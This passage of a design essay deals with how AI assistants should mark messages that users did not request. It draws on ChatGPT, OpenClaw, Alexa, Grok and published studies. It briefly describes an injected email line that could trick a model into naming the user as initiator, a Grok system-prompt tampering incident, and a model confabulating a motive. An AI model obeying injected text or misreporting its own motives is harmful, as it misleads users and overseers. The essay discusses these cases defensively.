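If that is right, ChatGPT was responding to an empty user turn and hadn't decided to write to anyone. When the user asked whether it had started the conversation, the chat already contained an opening question that it had apparently written, so "Yes, I did!" was a plausible guess, and the model invented a kindly motive to match. The headline of Tech.co's *OpenAI Responds to ChatGPT ‘Coming Alive’ Fears* (2024) suggests that some people feared ChatGPT was coming alive. Only OpenAI could check what had happened, so outsiders have to take its account on trust. Laptop Mag raised the possibility that someone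 had manipulated the chat, and before OpenAI responded it had speculated that the company was testing a new feature.

A trigger record would have listed the blank message's number under "message answered", and support staff could have used that entry to explain the event. The record would also have allowed a simple safeguard, in which the software refuses to run the model on an empty user turn.

Code makes mistakes too, but they are easier to find and correct. If the price monitor writes the wrong initiator, it will probably do so every time, and one fix will correct every later message. A model may label nineteen messages correctly and get the twentieth wrong because the conversation was worded slightly differently. Someone can also manipulate a model through the text it reads. An email in the user's inbox could contain the sentence "The user requested this summary", and a model labeling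 its own message might then name the user as the initiator. The email can't alter a field that the code filled in before the model read the inbox.

Slack's *Developing an agent* describes a narrower use of this approach. An agent that posts a message in Slack also sets a session status, which Slack uses to tell whether the message is part of an agent interaction or an ordinary notification. Slack therefore doesn't have to infer this from the wording, although the agent's developer can still set the status wrongly.

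The model may be the only part of the system that can explain why a price drop seemed worth mentioning, so it can help write that explanation. But it shouldn't decide whether the message counts as a reply.

### An alert that lands under the wrong question

The record matters most when messages cross. Suppose the user is still comparing hotels the next morning and the following happens within 14 seconds.

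| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | The monitor finds a new rate at the Aurora, and the software starts the model. |
| 09:14:07 | The user asks whether the Hotel Miradouro includes breakfast. |
| 09:14:09 | The alert about the Aurora appears: "Good news! It's down to €140 a night, breakfast included." |
| 09:14:16 | The reply appears and explains that breakfast at the Miradouro costs €15 extra. |

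At 09:14:09 the user has good reason to think that the Miradouro includes breakfast. Seven seconds later the assistant appears to contradict itself, and a user who has already switched to the booking page won't see the correction.

Software that treats any assistant message after a question as the answer would make the same mistake as the user. The start time shows the error in this case, because the model began writing the alert five seconds before the user asked the question. But times alone aren't reliable, because if the monitor had found the new rate at 09:14:08, the model would have started writing the alert after the question, and the two would still have been unrelated. The software needs the "message answered" field, which contains "none" for the alert and the question's number for the reply.

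Both agents have rules to reduce such collisions. Hermes starts a heartbeat only when the conversation is idle, and it handles any waiting user message first. OpenClaw skips a heartbeat when the conversation is busy and tries again later. These rules control only when the model starts, so they don't cover a question that arrives while it is writing. The app should check again just before it shows an alert. If the user has asked something in the meantime, the app can hold the alert until the reply has appeared. An alert about a hotel price can wait a few seconds, but a warning about fraud on the user's bank card should appear at once, with a mark that is hard to miss.

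The typing indicator can mislead the user before the text arrives. OpenClaw shows one during a heartbeat if the chat app supports it, so someone who has just asked about breakfast may think the answer is coming. Hermes shows no indicator during a heartbeat, which seems better.

Crossed messages can also confuse the model. A hidden trigger message and a real question may end up side by side, perhaps because the first run failed. If the software merges them to satisfy a provider's rules, the model receives a single user turn written partly by software and partly by a person. It may then answer both parts in one message, which no single entry under "message answered" would describe. It is safer to keep the trigger message out of that turn and run it separately later.

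### A suggestion that turns into a request

On Monday a timer runs the model, which writes, "I could look for hotels nearer the river." The user doesn't respond. On Thursday the user asks what is left to do for the trip, and the assistant answers, "You asked me to find hotels nearer the river, so here are five."

The user never asked for this, but the stored conversation contains a timer-generated message in the user role, followed by the assistant's offer. When the software sends this history back to the model on Thursday, the model may reasonably interpret Monday's exchange as the user raising the subject. The error is more likely in long conversations, because software often replaces older messages with a summary to save space. Once a summary contains "The user wants a hotel nearer the river", the model can no longer check that claim against the original wording.

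OpenClaw handles a related case well, in which one agent sends a prompt into another conversation. The prompt keeps the user role because model providers expect it, but OpenClaw stores its true source and adds a visible marker containing "isUser=false" for the model to read. Developers could do the same with every hidden trigger message. The marker only helps the model interpret the text, and someone could type the same characters, so software that checks whether the user authorised an action should consult the stored source instead.

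Summaries need a similar rule. Each claim in a summary that the user asked for something should include the number of a message the user wrote. If there is no such message, the idea should be described as the assistant's suggestion.

Some developers avoid the problem by keeping proactive messages out of the main history. OpenClaw can run each heartbeat in a fresh session without the earlier conversation, which also cuts the text the model has to process from about 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to between 2,000 and 5,000. But the model then lacks context that might have made its message useful. Proto's *Proactive messages* describes a website chat tool that goes further and leaves its opening messages out of the conversation history. If a visitor responds to one, the history starts with that response, and a later reader could conclude that the visitor spoke first.

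Standing requests are the most awkward case. OpenClaw's heartbeat checklist is an ordinary file, and the user can let the model update it when it becomes stale. The model may then add "Look for hotels nearer the river" on Monday and follow its own instruction on Tuesday. If the record shows only that Tuesday's message relied on the checklist, the message looks like something the user arranged. The standing request field should include who wrote each instruction, because a user who lets the model edit the list hasn't personally requested everything the model adds.

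### An approval logged as a request

A dot submitted the forgotten invoice after its tester approved it. The activity log could easily read "Invoice sent, requested by user", because software that checks only the last event before the invoice went out would find the user's approval.

An accurate log would keep the steps apart:

- **10:02** The assistant finds the unsent invoice and proposes to send it. No standing request.
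- **10:05** The user approves version 2, for €480, addressed to the client's accounts department.
- **10:05** The assistant sends version 2.

The confirmation, "Your invoice is on its way", is a reply to the approval, but its record should also link back to the proposal. Someone who later asks why the invoice went out that day can then see that the assistant proposed it and the user agreed.

A user who approves the final version of a message gives the assistant as much permission to send it as a user who requests it. But approval is a poor guide to where the idea came from and how much thought the user gave it, since people may approve things without reading them closely.

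If the company logs every approved proposal as a request, a feature that pesters people into tapping "Approve" will seem to be in high demand. An assistant that uses the same log to learn the user's habits might infer that the user often asks for help with invoices, and offer that help more often. It could also treat one approval as a standing request to send all future invoices, which the user never made.

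Suggested prompts create a milder form of the problem. In Slack, an agent receives the same event whether the user typed a message or clicked one that the developer had written in advance. The agent's response is a reply either way, so "requested by user" is correct. But a company can't tell from that event alone which requests users wrote in their own words. It would need another field to record who wrote the text. The same field would also work for messages that Codex suggests the user send next and for an invoice that the user edits before approving.

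## Choosing a mark the user will notice

A trigger record lets an app identify the message about the internet bill as one nobody asked for. The user can't see that record, so the app also needs a *mark*, which is anything the user can see or hear that shows a message is not a reply. A mark can be the message's place, wording or appearance, or a sound. The designer should choose the place first, because a message on its own page needs fewer other marks than one directly under a question about hotels.

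Designers will find little published guidance on this. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019), by Amershi, Weld, Horvitz and colleagues, sets out 18 guidelines, which 49 design practitioners tested against 20 products. A system should, for example, time its services to suit what the user is doing, be easy to dismiss, and make clear why it acted as it did. Explaining what triggered a message would satisfy the last of these. But none of the 18 covers showing whether the user or the system started an exchange, and neither did any of Horvitz's principles twenty years earlier.

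Newer guidance for chat interfaces tends to assume that the user starts the conversation. *Conversational bubbles*, from Cloudscape, the design system of Amazon's cloud business, recommends making the user's messages look clearly different from the AI's. It calls an AI message a "response" and has no pattern for one the AI sends unasked.

### A page of its own

ChatGPT Pulse showed its unasked messages as visual cards, separate from the user's conversations. The user could scan the cards or open them for more detail. Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Feature Offers Users a Personalized Daily Briefing* (2025) gives the number as five to ten a day. In the sample OpenAI published at launch, the day's cards ended with "That's all for today", the subjects planned for the next day and a button for changing them.

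This arrangement makes the origin of a message fairly obvious, because users don't ask questions on the page where the cards appear. It also lets them read everything at once, at a time they choose. The drawback is that they have another place to check, and a message that can't wait may sit unread. Platformer's *ChatGPT develops a Pulse* called the cards "a new feed to scroll", although OpenAI had designed them to run out.

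A separate page marks unasked messages only while they stay on it. If a user asked a follow-up question about a Pulse card, the card joined their ordinary conversation history. Someone who opens such a chat months later may remember the follow-up and assume that they asked for the original update too. The app should therefore label the card before moving it.

The page can also mislead users if it mixes messages with different origins. ChatGPT now has a Scheduled page, where users create tasks and review the results. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, connecting a financial account may also create a task there called "Weekly finances update". The same help article includes the question "Why did I receive a Weekly finances update I did not create?" Existing users of the finance feature may get a single notification when the task appears, but someone who misses it will find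 the task among those they set up themselves. A line under the task's title, such as "ChatGPT added this when you connected your bank", would explain where it came from.

### A label in the thread

If an unasked message belongs in the conversation, perhaps because the user needs to discuss it or because it concerns a trip they are planning there, the app can put a short label above it, such as "Not a reply".

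*System Messages* (2026) is an unsigned design framework for Microsoft's Copilot chat and should not be taken for Microsoft policy. It separates what Copilot writes from neutral notices such as "Screen sharing ended". The notices never have Copilot's avatar or a chat bubble, so the user can't mistake them for Copilot talking. The framework has no category for a message that Copilot starts, but a designer can combine its two styles. The software adds a neutral line to the thread, based on the trigger record, and the assistant's message follows in its usual bubble.

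The framework also sensibly keeps a notice in the thread permanently if the user would need to know about it when they came back the next day. A confirmation that the user has copied some text can disappear after a moment. The user would clearly still need to know the origin of the Aurora message, so that notice should be permanent.

A label takes up a line, and people may skip small grey text to get to the message. A horizontal rule across the whole thread is harder to miss. The framework uses one to mark the end of a session, and it would work equally well between the last answer about hotels and an unrelated message about a bill. Neither helps much outside the thread, though. A phone notification may show only the first words of the message, and a user who copies the text to send to their partner will probably leave out the label.

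### A badge, or nothing but the text

A badge, such as a dot on an icon, shows that a message is waiting without displaying it. The user decides when to open the message and already knows that they didn't ask for it. This suits people who are concentrating on something else. But a badge doesn't show how urgent the message is, and some users will never open it. A badge with two meanings also fails to distinguish unasked messages from replies. AToM CoWriter's dot had two meanings, and so would a badge that an assistant used for both finished replies and proactive messages.

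The easiest choice is to put the message in the thread as ordinary text, worded to show that it isn't a reply. This works in every channel, but only for users who read the opening words carefully. It is acceptable in a text message, where there is no alternative, but in an app it is better to add a label as well.

For most products, the choice depends on how closely the message relates to the conversation and how soon the user needs it. A daily set of suggestions can go on a separate page. The Aurora message is about the trip under discussion, so it can appear in the thread with a label. The internet bill has nothing to do with Lisbon and can wait a day, so a badge or a separate page would suit it better than the hotel thread.

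### Apple's italics

Apple has tried italics as a very light mark for AI-written summaries, which iPhones can use to condense several notifications into one. The BBC and other publishers complained that these summaries misrepresented their headlines, and in January 2025 Apple suspended them for news and entertainment apps. The same update, iOS 18.3, italicized the remaining summaries on the lock screen to distinguish them from ordinary notifications, as Gruber (2025) noted on his blog, Daring Fireball. It also added a warning in the settings that summaries "may contain errors".

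News summaries returned in a test version of iOS 26 later that year. They were still in italics, but each also had a permanent line reading "Summarized by Apple Intelligence", according to 9to5Mac's *Here’s what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26*. Summaries from other kinds of app had only the italics.

Italics show that text is different but not how, so a reader could take them for a quotation or emphasis. A designer who put proactive messages in italics would still have to explain what the italics meant. Apple seems to have accepted this ambiguity for summaries of group chats but decided that news summaries needed a written label. These choices reflect a designer's judgement and are not evidence that readers noticed either mark. Apple was also marking who wrote the text, whereas a mark on a proactive message has to show who started the exchange.

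A coloured bubble has this weakness too. The marks also differ in where they continue to work:

| Mark | When the user scrolls back later | With a screen reader | In a text message or copied text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate page | Works while the message stays there | Works if the page has a clear heading | Lost |
| Label above the message | Works if permanent | Works if it is real text, placed before the message | Usually lost |
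| Colour or italics | Works for those who know the code | Usually lost | Lost |
| Sound on arrival | Lost | Works, but may overlap with speech | Lost |
| Opening sentence | Works | Works | Works |

Only the opening sentence works everywhere, so every proactive message should have one that makes sense without the other marks.

### The Codellaborator experiment

Few experiments have compared unprompted help with and without visible signs of what the assistant is doing. *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of a programming assistant on 18 computer science students. Each student did three Python tasks, one with each version, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers varied the order of the versions to balance out practice effects.

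- **PromptOnly** helped only when the student asked, either in a chat message or in a comment in the code.
- **CodeGhost** also sent messages and edited code unprompted, for example after the student had run the program or been idle for 30 seconds.
- **Codellaborator** did the same but added signs of its presence. It had its own moving cursor, with a small bubble for states such as "Thinking...", and a purple highlight on new code. It could also attach a conversation to the relevant line of code.

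After each task the students rated their agreement with statements about the experience, from 1 to 7. The average ratings were:

| | PromptOnly | CodeGhost | Codellaborator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt disrupted | 1.56 | 4.61 | 3.78 |
| Aware of the AI's actions | 6.56 | 4.17 | 5.44 |

Both proactive versions were clearly more disruptive than PromptOnly. The signs of presence appear to have helped, but neither the difference in disruption between CodeGhost and Codellaborator (p = 0.131) nor the difference in awareness was statistically significant. The paper's abstract nevertheless concludes that the added features "alleviated disruptions" and improved awareness, which is more than the ratings support. With only 18 students, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit.

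The interviews broadly agree with the averages. Eight students said the assistant's visible presence made them more aware of what it was doing, and one commented that it was "really clear when the AI was taking the turn". Four found the presence distracting, and two thought it took up too much of the screen.

Even a significant result would have been hard to apply to a chat thread. Codellaborator added the cursor and the attached conversations together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. The students also rated how aware they were of the AI's actions, but nobody tested whether they could later tell which messages they had asked for. The purple highlight would have helped little with that, because it faded after five seconds.

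The study does give a reason to keep unprompted help. Students took an average of 34.5 seconds to read and make sense of each contribution from PromptOnly, but under 20 seconds with either proactive version. Pu and colleagues suggest that help is easier to understand when it arrives at a relevant moment. Another possible explanation is that the unprompted messages were shorter, since many only acknowledged finished code and offered more help.

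### The Echo's yellow light

Smart speakers need a mark that works without a screen. On Amazon's Echo, the light pulses blue while the voice assistant, Alexa, responds to something a person has said and yellow for a notification, according to Amazon's *Indicator Guidance*. Amazon's *AVS UX Notifications*, written for companies that build Alexa into their own products, also requires a particular sound whenever a notification arrives. If the product has coloured lights, they flash yellow on arrival and then pulse slowly until the user has heard the waiting notifications. Amazon chose yellow to keep these patterns distinct from Alexa's normal states.

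The sound and light work as a badge, because Alexa doesn't read the notification aloud until somebody asks. In Amazon's example, Emma is cooking when she hears a chime and sees the yellow light. She asks, "Alexa, what did I miss?" and Alexa reads her three notifications. Emma can't mistake them for the answer to an earlier question, because she has just asked to hear them.

Digital Trends' *What the lights on your Amazon Echo device mean* says the meaning of the colours "isn't obvious at first", and the yellow light is no help to someone in another room. The light also doesn't show whether Emma set up the alert, so Alexa would have to include that when it reads the alert aloud.

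Alexa has a more intrusive option for household appliances. According to Amazon's *Alexa.ProactiveNotificationSource Interface 3.0*, once a customer has switched on announcements, Alexa speaks as soon as an appliance needs attention, using fixed sentences such as "Your dryer is done". Users can easily tell that the dryer triggered this message. "Your food in the oven is ready" is riskier. If someone asks Alexa whether the chicken needs longer just as the oven's timer ends, the announcement sounds like an answer about the chicken, although it only means that the time is up. "The oven's timer has finished" would be just as short and much harder to misunderstand.

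### Marks for people who can't see them

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), published by the standards body W3C, don't allow colour to be the only visual means of conveying information (criterion 1.4.1). A proactive message therefore needs more than a pale yellow bubble, which some users can't distinguish from a white one. Adding the words "Not a reply" fixes this for people who can see the screen.

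Blind users often rely on a screen reader, which turns the contents of the screen into speech or braille. If the user is working elsewhere on the page, the screen reader may not announce a new message. WCAG criterion 4.1.3 covers a similar case. It requires web pages to identify status messages in their code, so that a screen reader can announce them without moving the user away from what they are doing. According to W3C's *Understanding SC 4.1.3 Status Messages (Level AA)*, the aim is to make people aware of important changes without interrupting them unnecessarily.

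The DAISY Consortium's *Status messages* explains that a status message reports only the result of an action, a wait, the progress of a process or an error. A note about an internet bill is none of these, so an app could arguably meet the criterion without announcing the note to screen readers. But that would misread the criterion's purpose, because blind users would miss a note that sighted users see arrive.

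The usual technique is to give part of the page a role that screen readers recognise. The short unofficial guide *4.1.3 Status Messages*, by a11ybot, lists three that matter for chat. The "log" role is for content that grows in order, such as a conversation. The "status" role produces a polite announcement, which waits for a pause in the speech, while "alert" produces one that may interrupt. A message about the internet bill should use "status", while a warning about fraud on the user's bank card justifies "alert".

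The order of the label and the message in the page's code also matters. A sighted person takes in both almost together, but a screen reader goes through them one at a time in that order. If the label comes after the message, the user hears the whole text about the bill before learning that it wasn't a reply. This can happen even when the label appears above the message on the screen.

### Wording the message

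A proactive message should open with what the assistant noticed, why it is writing, and whether the user arranged this earlier. "Your internet bill went over $60, the limit you set on 3 March" covers all three. If the user arranged nothing, the assistant can write, "A new internet bill arrived in your email, and it's higher than last month's. You don't have an alert for this."

When an unasked message gives the reason it was sent, it can easily sound like a continuation of an earlier answer. One of OpenAI's sample cards for Pulse began, "You've been optimizing school holidays into long weekends", and offered advice on train tickets as "a smart add-on". This gives the user a good idea of why the subject came up. It does no harm on a Pulse card, but in a thread "add-on" would suggest that the advice belonged to an earlier answer.

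Some common phrases imply a request or leave the user to guess at the subject:

| Phrase to avoid | What the user may conclude | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure, here's your bill update" | They have just asked for it | "A new internet bill arrived today" |
| "Following up on your internet costs" | They discussed this before | "Your internet bill is $13 higher than last month" |
| "Good news! It's down to €140" | "It" is the hotel they last asked about | "The Hotel Aurora's price has fallen to €140" |
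| "I thought you'd want to know" | The assistant has some reason, but they can't tell what | "I'm writing because your bill passed the limit you set" |

When a proactive message concerns something the user recently asked about, the assistant should also say what it hasn't checked. For the Aurora, "I haven't checked whether it has a lift" prevents the most serious mistake, even if the user skips the label.

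The explanation should be brief. *System Messages* recommends a single sentence or a fragment for a notice, without openings such as "Please note that", and the same limit suits a label. Details such as the exact time of the trigger can go behind a link for the few users who want them.

### One bill, four channels

Suppose an assistant finds in a user's connected email that their internet bill has risen from $55 to $68, and the user has never set up an alert for it. A careless message would read, "Your internet bill has gone up to $68! You could get the same speed for $49. Want me to switch you?"

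**Chat thread.** The software adds a label reading "Not a reply. New internet bill in your email, 4 November." The assistant's message follows:

> Your internet bill went up from $55 to $68 this month. Another provider advertises the same speed for $49, but I haven't checked its fees or contract. You don't have an alert for this bill.

Two buttons below the message read "Open the bill" and "Stop messages about bills". "Open the bill" comes first to encourage the user to check the bill before changing provider. If the user had set a limit of $60, the label would read "From your bill alert, set on 3 March", and the last sentence of the message would be left out.

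**Text message.** Dots and Gemini Tasks can both write by text, where the app can't add a label or a coloured bubble. The words have to do everything:

> This message from your AI assistant is not a reply. I saw in your email that your internet bill rose from $55 to $68. You had not set an alert. You can text WHY for more or QUIET to stop these messages.

This message fits within 160 characters, the traditional limit for a single text. Its origin comes first because a phone's lock screen may cut off the rest. It omits the other provider's offer, which the user can ask for.

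**Voice speaker.** The speaker plays its notification sound, shows its light and waits. When the user asks what they missed, it answers:

> You have one notice, and it isn't from an alert you set. A new internet bill came to your email today, and it's higher than last month's. Would you like the details?

A listener can't glance back at a label, so the message's origin again comes first. The speaker leaves out the amounts because other people in the room may be listening.

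**Screen reader.** The app sends a polite announcement and leaves the user's cursor where it was:

> New message from the assistant, not a reply. Subject: internet bill.

When the user moves to the message, they hear the label from the chat thread and then the full text. Each button needs a name that makes sense on its own, because someone moving from button to button hears the names without the message around them. For example, "Stop messages about bills" is clearer than "Stop".

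### When marks turn into clutter

Users may stop noticing a mark they see often, a problem studied in hospitals as *alert fatigue*. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts. Repetition seems to be part of the cause. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker et al., 2017) examined the records of 112 primary-care clinicians and found that the likelihood of a clinician accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder during the same visit.

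People can quickly lose interest in a repeated warning. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used brain scans to measure responses to computer security warnings. Activity in visual areas of the brain dropped sharply the second time people saw the same warning. Warnings whose appearance changed held attention better.

The objection applies more strongly to marks that demand attention than to a quiet label. A chime before every message would soon annoy people, and changing the chime to keep it noticeable would annoy them more. A label only has to help someone who is already reading the message, whereas a drug alert has to stop a busy doctor. People still use the sender's name on an email, even though every email has one, because the name varies. Similarly, a label is informative in a thread that mixes replies with unasked messages,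 as long as the replies don't have one. The label should therefore keep the same appearance, so that users learn to recognise it at a glance.

Much of the fatigue comes from the messages themselves, and a mark can't make up for an assistant writing too often. Students in the Codellaborator study ignored or didn't notice 138 of the assistant's 398 unprompted contributions. The most frequent trigger was finishing a block of code, and students ignored about half of the resulting contributions. The software adapted somewhat, waiting another 30 seconds before its next offer of help each time a student ignored one made while they were idle.

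To send fewer messages, an assistant needs a way to decide which are worth sending. *When Should the Agent Speak?*, An's survey of timing in always-on assistants, applies much the same rule as Horvitz but notes that developers still lack an agreed measure of whether an interruption was worthwhile. Without one, an assistant can't easily learn from experience which interruptions are worthwhile.

Grouping minor messages often works better than giving them a fainter mark. Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues tested grouping on 237 smartphone users in *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (2019). People who received their notifications in three batches a day felt more attentive and more in control of their phones than those who received them as usual. People who received none felt more anxious and worried more about missing something. The study covered ordinary phone notifications,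 but it suggests that an assistant with several minor things to report should send them together at a set time.

Grouping suits messages that will be just as useful a few hours later. For example, five price changes can share one evening message under one label. If the user set up four of the alerts and the assistant added the fifth, the message should list the fifth separately, because a shared heading such as "Your alerts" would suggest the user had set it up too. A fare that expires that afternoon shouldn't wait for the batch if the user has asked to hear about it.

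A lighter mark is enough when the origin matters little. One student in the Codellaborator study thought a red underline would be enough for a corrected syntax error, and Pu and colleagues recommend matching the prominence of the assistant's signals to the importance of its actions. In a thread, an assistant could explain a new kind of message fully the first time, then shorten the label to "Bill alert" or "Not a reply" and let the user tap it for the explanation. The Aurora message should keep its sentence about the lift even if the user has seen many alerts, because the user can't have learned about this hotel's lift from earlier ones.

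## Unrequested material inside a requested answer

Suppose the traveller asks whether the Hotel Aurora has a lift, and the assistant answers, "Yes, to every floor. You may also want travel insurance, and Tejo Cover has good rates for people over 70." The trigger record correctly shows that this message answers the traveller's question, so a label reading "Not a reply" would be false. But without any mark, the insurance tip looks like part of the answer. A label, a badge or a separate page applies to a whole message, so it can't mark the insurance tip alone.

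Unrequested additions come in four kinds:

- **A warning the user needs:** "The lift is out of service on your first night."
- **A related fact:** "The lift also goes up to the roof terrace."
- **An offer of further help:** "Shall I check the other hotels on your list?"
- **Material that serves someone else:** the recommendation of Tejo Cover, if the insurer pays for it.

The wording of an addition doesn't always show its purpose. "Medical care abroad can be expensive" may be a sincere warning or the start of a sales pitch, so it is safer to test each addition than to judge it by its tone.

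### Two questions for each addition

Whether the asker would take the question to cover a piece of information depends on the conversation as well as the wording of the question. A user who has said that their mother can't manage stairs would expect an answer about the lift to mention six steps at the front door. Someone who asked because they have a heavy suitcase might be glad to hear about the steps, but would probably not think they had asked about them.

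One test for an unrequested sentence is whether the assistant would still include it if only the user gained from it. This is more precise than asking whose interest the sentence serves, because many useful sentences benefit several people. A hotel, for example, gains from any honest recommendation. The user can't apply the test by reading the text, since a paid recommendation and an honest one may use the same words, so the company has to know the answer and store it.

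| Does the question cover it? | Whom does it serve? | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The user | Steps at the hotel door | No mark |
| No | The user | The roof terrace | A few words to show that it is extra, or cut it |
| No | Someone else | Tejo Cover's insurance | Move it out of the answer and label it as an ad, or cut it |
| Yes | Someone else | A hotel that pays for a recommendation | Keep it out of the answer, and name the payer wherever it appears |

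The paid hotel recommendation is the most dangerous of these. A user who asks which hotel to book expects the assistant to name one, so there is no change of subject to reveal that the recommendation is paid.

Offers of further help are hard to judge because they often benefit both the user and the company. Checking the other hotels would help the traveller, and it would also keep them in the app. One way to apply OpenAI's commitment to put the user's benefit first is to ask whether the company would keep an offer if it made conversations shorter. The company would probably keep an offer to check the remaining hotels, but probably not a question at the end of every answer, including answers that leave nothing to do.

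### Why some additions need no mark

If a customer who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks how much ibuprofen is safe in a day, a good pharmacist also warns them that the two drugs together can cause bleeding. The customer doesn't know to ask about that. An assistant that answered only the literal question would fail the people who most need help.

Putting "You didn't ask about this" above a warning could do harm, because the warning would look optional and some users would skip it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) promises ChatGPT users easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, and presenting a warning as an aside is hard to reconcile with that promise. Marking every small addition would also make answers tiresome to read, and users don't need a label to understand why an answer about train times mentions the platform.

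This argument for volunteering information seems right for warnings and for facts that the question plainly calls for. But it works only because the user can assume that the assistant chose each sentence for their benefit. Anyone who pays to have a sentence included takes advantage of that assumption, so the argument doesn't cover sentences that are there to serve someone else's interest. The argument also gets weaker as the assistant adds more. Five related facts after a one-line answer can make the answer hard to find, even if each is harmless alone, and cutting most of them is better than marking them all.

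### Google Home and the film

On 16 March 2017, people who said "Tell me about my day" to Google's smart speaker heard the weather, their commute time and their calendar. Then, according to VentureBeat, the speaker added, "By the way, Disney's live action Beauty and the Beast opens today." The promotion lasted about 15 seconds and invited listeners to ask for something about Belle, the heroine. VentureBeat's reporters tried this repeatedly and got error messages.

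ChannelNews' *Google Home Trials Audio Advertising* notes that the speaker used its usual voice, with nothing to distinguish the promotion from the summary. Google denied that the promotion was an ad and described Disney as a partner sharing its tales. TechSpot cites a source familiar with the partnership who said no money was exchanged. Google withdrew the promotion within hours of videos appearing online.

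The film fails on both questions. A request to hear about "my day" covers the user's own appointments and perhaps a storm warning, but hardly a studio's release date, unless the user had planned to see the film. Mentioning the film also served Disney, whether or not Disney paid. "By the way" is enough to introduce a related fact but not a promotion, because listeners could tell from it that the subject was changing, but not on whose behalf.

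### Alexa's "by the way"

Amazon's Alexa also follows some answers with "By the way" and a suggestion, typically for another feature. In *Alexa gets better at predicting customers' goals* (2020), Anjishnu Kumar and Anand Rathi of Amazon describe a related system that guesses what the user wants next. If someone asks how long to steep tea, Alexa says five minutes and offers to set a timer. A less successful early prototype responded to a request for chicken recipes by offering to play chicken sounds.

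The tea timer does well on both questions. It isn't strictly part of the answer, but the user can see why Alexa is offering it, and phrasing it as a question shows that it is an offer. But a suggestion to try a new game after a weather report does little for the user, while Amazon gains if people use more of Alexa's features. Unwanted suggestions are also more of a burden in speech, because a listener can't skim past them. A fair limit would be one short offer, only when it continues the user's task, with a lasting setting to turn such offers off.

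### Grok's unrelated subject

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began adding comments about "white genocide" in South Africa to answers on X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast that asked Grok for a player's statistics. Grok gave them, then wrote about attacks on white farmers. Cheddar reports that Grok raised the same subject in response to questions about video games and about the streaming service Max bringing back the HBO name.

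xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, the instructions the model receives along with the user's words. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI didn't name the person who made it. When Fortune asked Grok for an explanation, it blamed an instruction from its "creators at xAI", as Nolan and Smith (2025), in *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*, report. That fits the company's account of an instruction, but a model's explanation is weak evidence of who gave the instruction or whether they had permission.

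A baseball fan who asks about statistics isn't asking about South African farms, so Grok's added material on them served whoever wanted the subject discussed. Unrequested material can therefore serve someone other than an advertiser. Marking it would not have solved the problem here, because it didn't belong in the answer at all. According to SpaceDaily, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, change its review process and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. Outsiders can search published prompts for instructions to add such material, provided the published version is the one in use. OpenAI has promised never to intentionally use system messages to compromise objectivity in ChatGPT, but that promise offers limited protection against an employee who ignores company policy.

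People caught the change within hours because the subject was so out of place. If the same instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, the slanted answers would have seemed on topic, and the change could have lasted much longer.

### ChatGPT's app suggestions

On 1 December 2025, Yuchen Jin posted that ChatGPT had displayed "Find a fitness class, Connect Peloton" during a conversation about a podcast interview with Musk. In the post, which Dataconomy (2025) reproduces, he took this for an ad and joked that OpenAI should at least match the next one to the topic. Other users reported repeated suggestions for Spotify. Subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan were especially annoyed.

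TechSpot reports that Daniel McAuley of OpenAI replied that the suggestion had no financial component and only invited the user to install Peloton's app. He conceded that the suggestion was confusing because it was irrelevant. TechRadar's *OpenAI walks back ad-like app suggestions in ChatGPT* reports that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote that "we fell short" and that OpenAI had turned the suggestions off while it improved the model's precision. It also reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that no ad tests were running and that any screenshots were "either not real or not ads".

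Both men may have been right. Nobody had paid for the Peloton suggestion, but it still promoted Peloton's business and OpenAI's new range of apps, and Jin hadn't asked about fitness. Users can't see whether a contract exists, so they have to judge by appearance. More precise suggestions would have annoyed fewer people but been easier to mistake for part of the answer. A line such as "App suggestion from OpenAI. Peloton didn't pay for this" would have answered the question users were asking.

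### How ChatGPT separates its ads

Real ads arrived two months later, when OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a US test on 9 February for logged-in adults on the Free plan and the cheap Go plan. By August, OpenAI had also launched ads in the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the more expensive plans have no ads, and neither do accounts the company identifies as belonging to people under 18.

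OpenAI says it always labels ads as sponsored and separates them visually from the answer. In its sample, a grocery company's listing for an enchilada kit appears below tips for a shared dinner. A note says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. The listing has its own headline, description, image and advertiser's name, so the user can see where it begins. Users can dismiss an ad, find out why they got it and look through the ads they have seen.

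OpenAI keeps ads separate from the wording of the answer, but the subject of the conversation still helps decide which ad appears. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* gives the example of a mattress ad beside advice on mattresses. If the user has allowed personalisation, OpenAI can also draw on their wider use of ChatGPT. Advertisers can suggest which conversations their products would be relevant to. OpenAI keeps ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics.

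This arrangement handles the question of whose interests the material serves far better than a paid sentence inside the answer would. Its weakness is that users can't check from the screen whether the ads leave the answer unchanged, as promised. In March, OpenAI reported that the ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them. It gave no figures, and people also don't dismiss ads they haven't noticed.

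### Whether people notice

In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested what happens without that separation. They built a chatbot that guessed the user's interests, picked a relevant product and worked it into the answer. They assigned 179 people to six groups of about 30. Each group used either GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5, with no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads. Participants spent roughly half an hour on writing and planning tasks and on questions of their own. In the labelled versions, each answer that contained an ad had a small blue "Sponsored" link at the bottom right.

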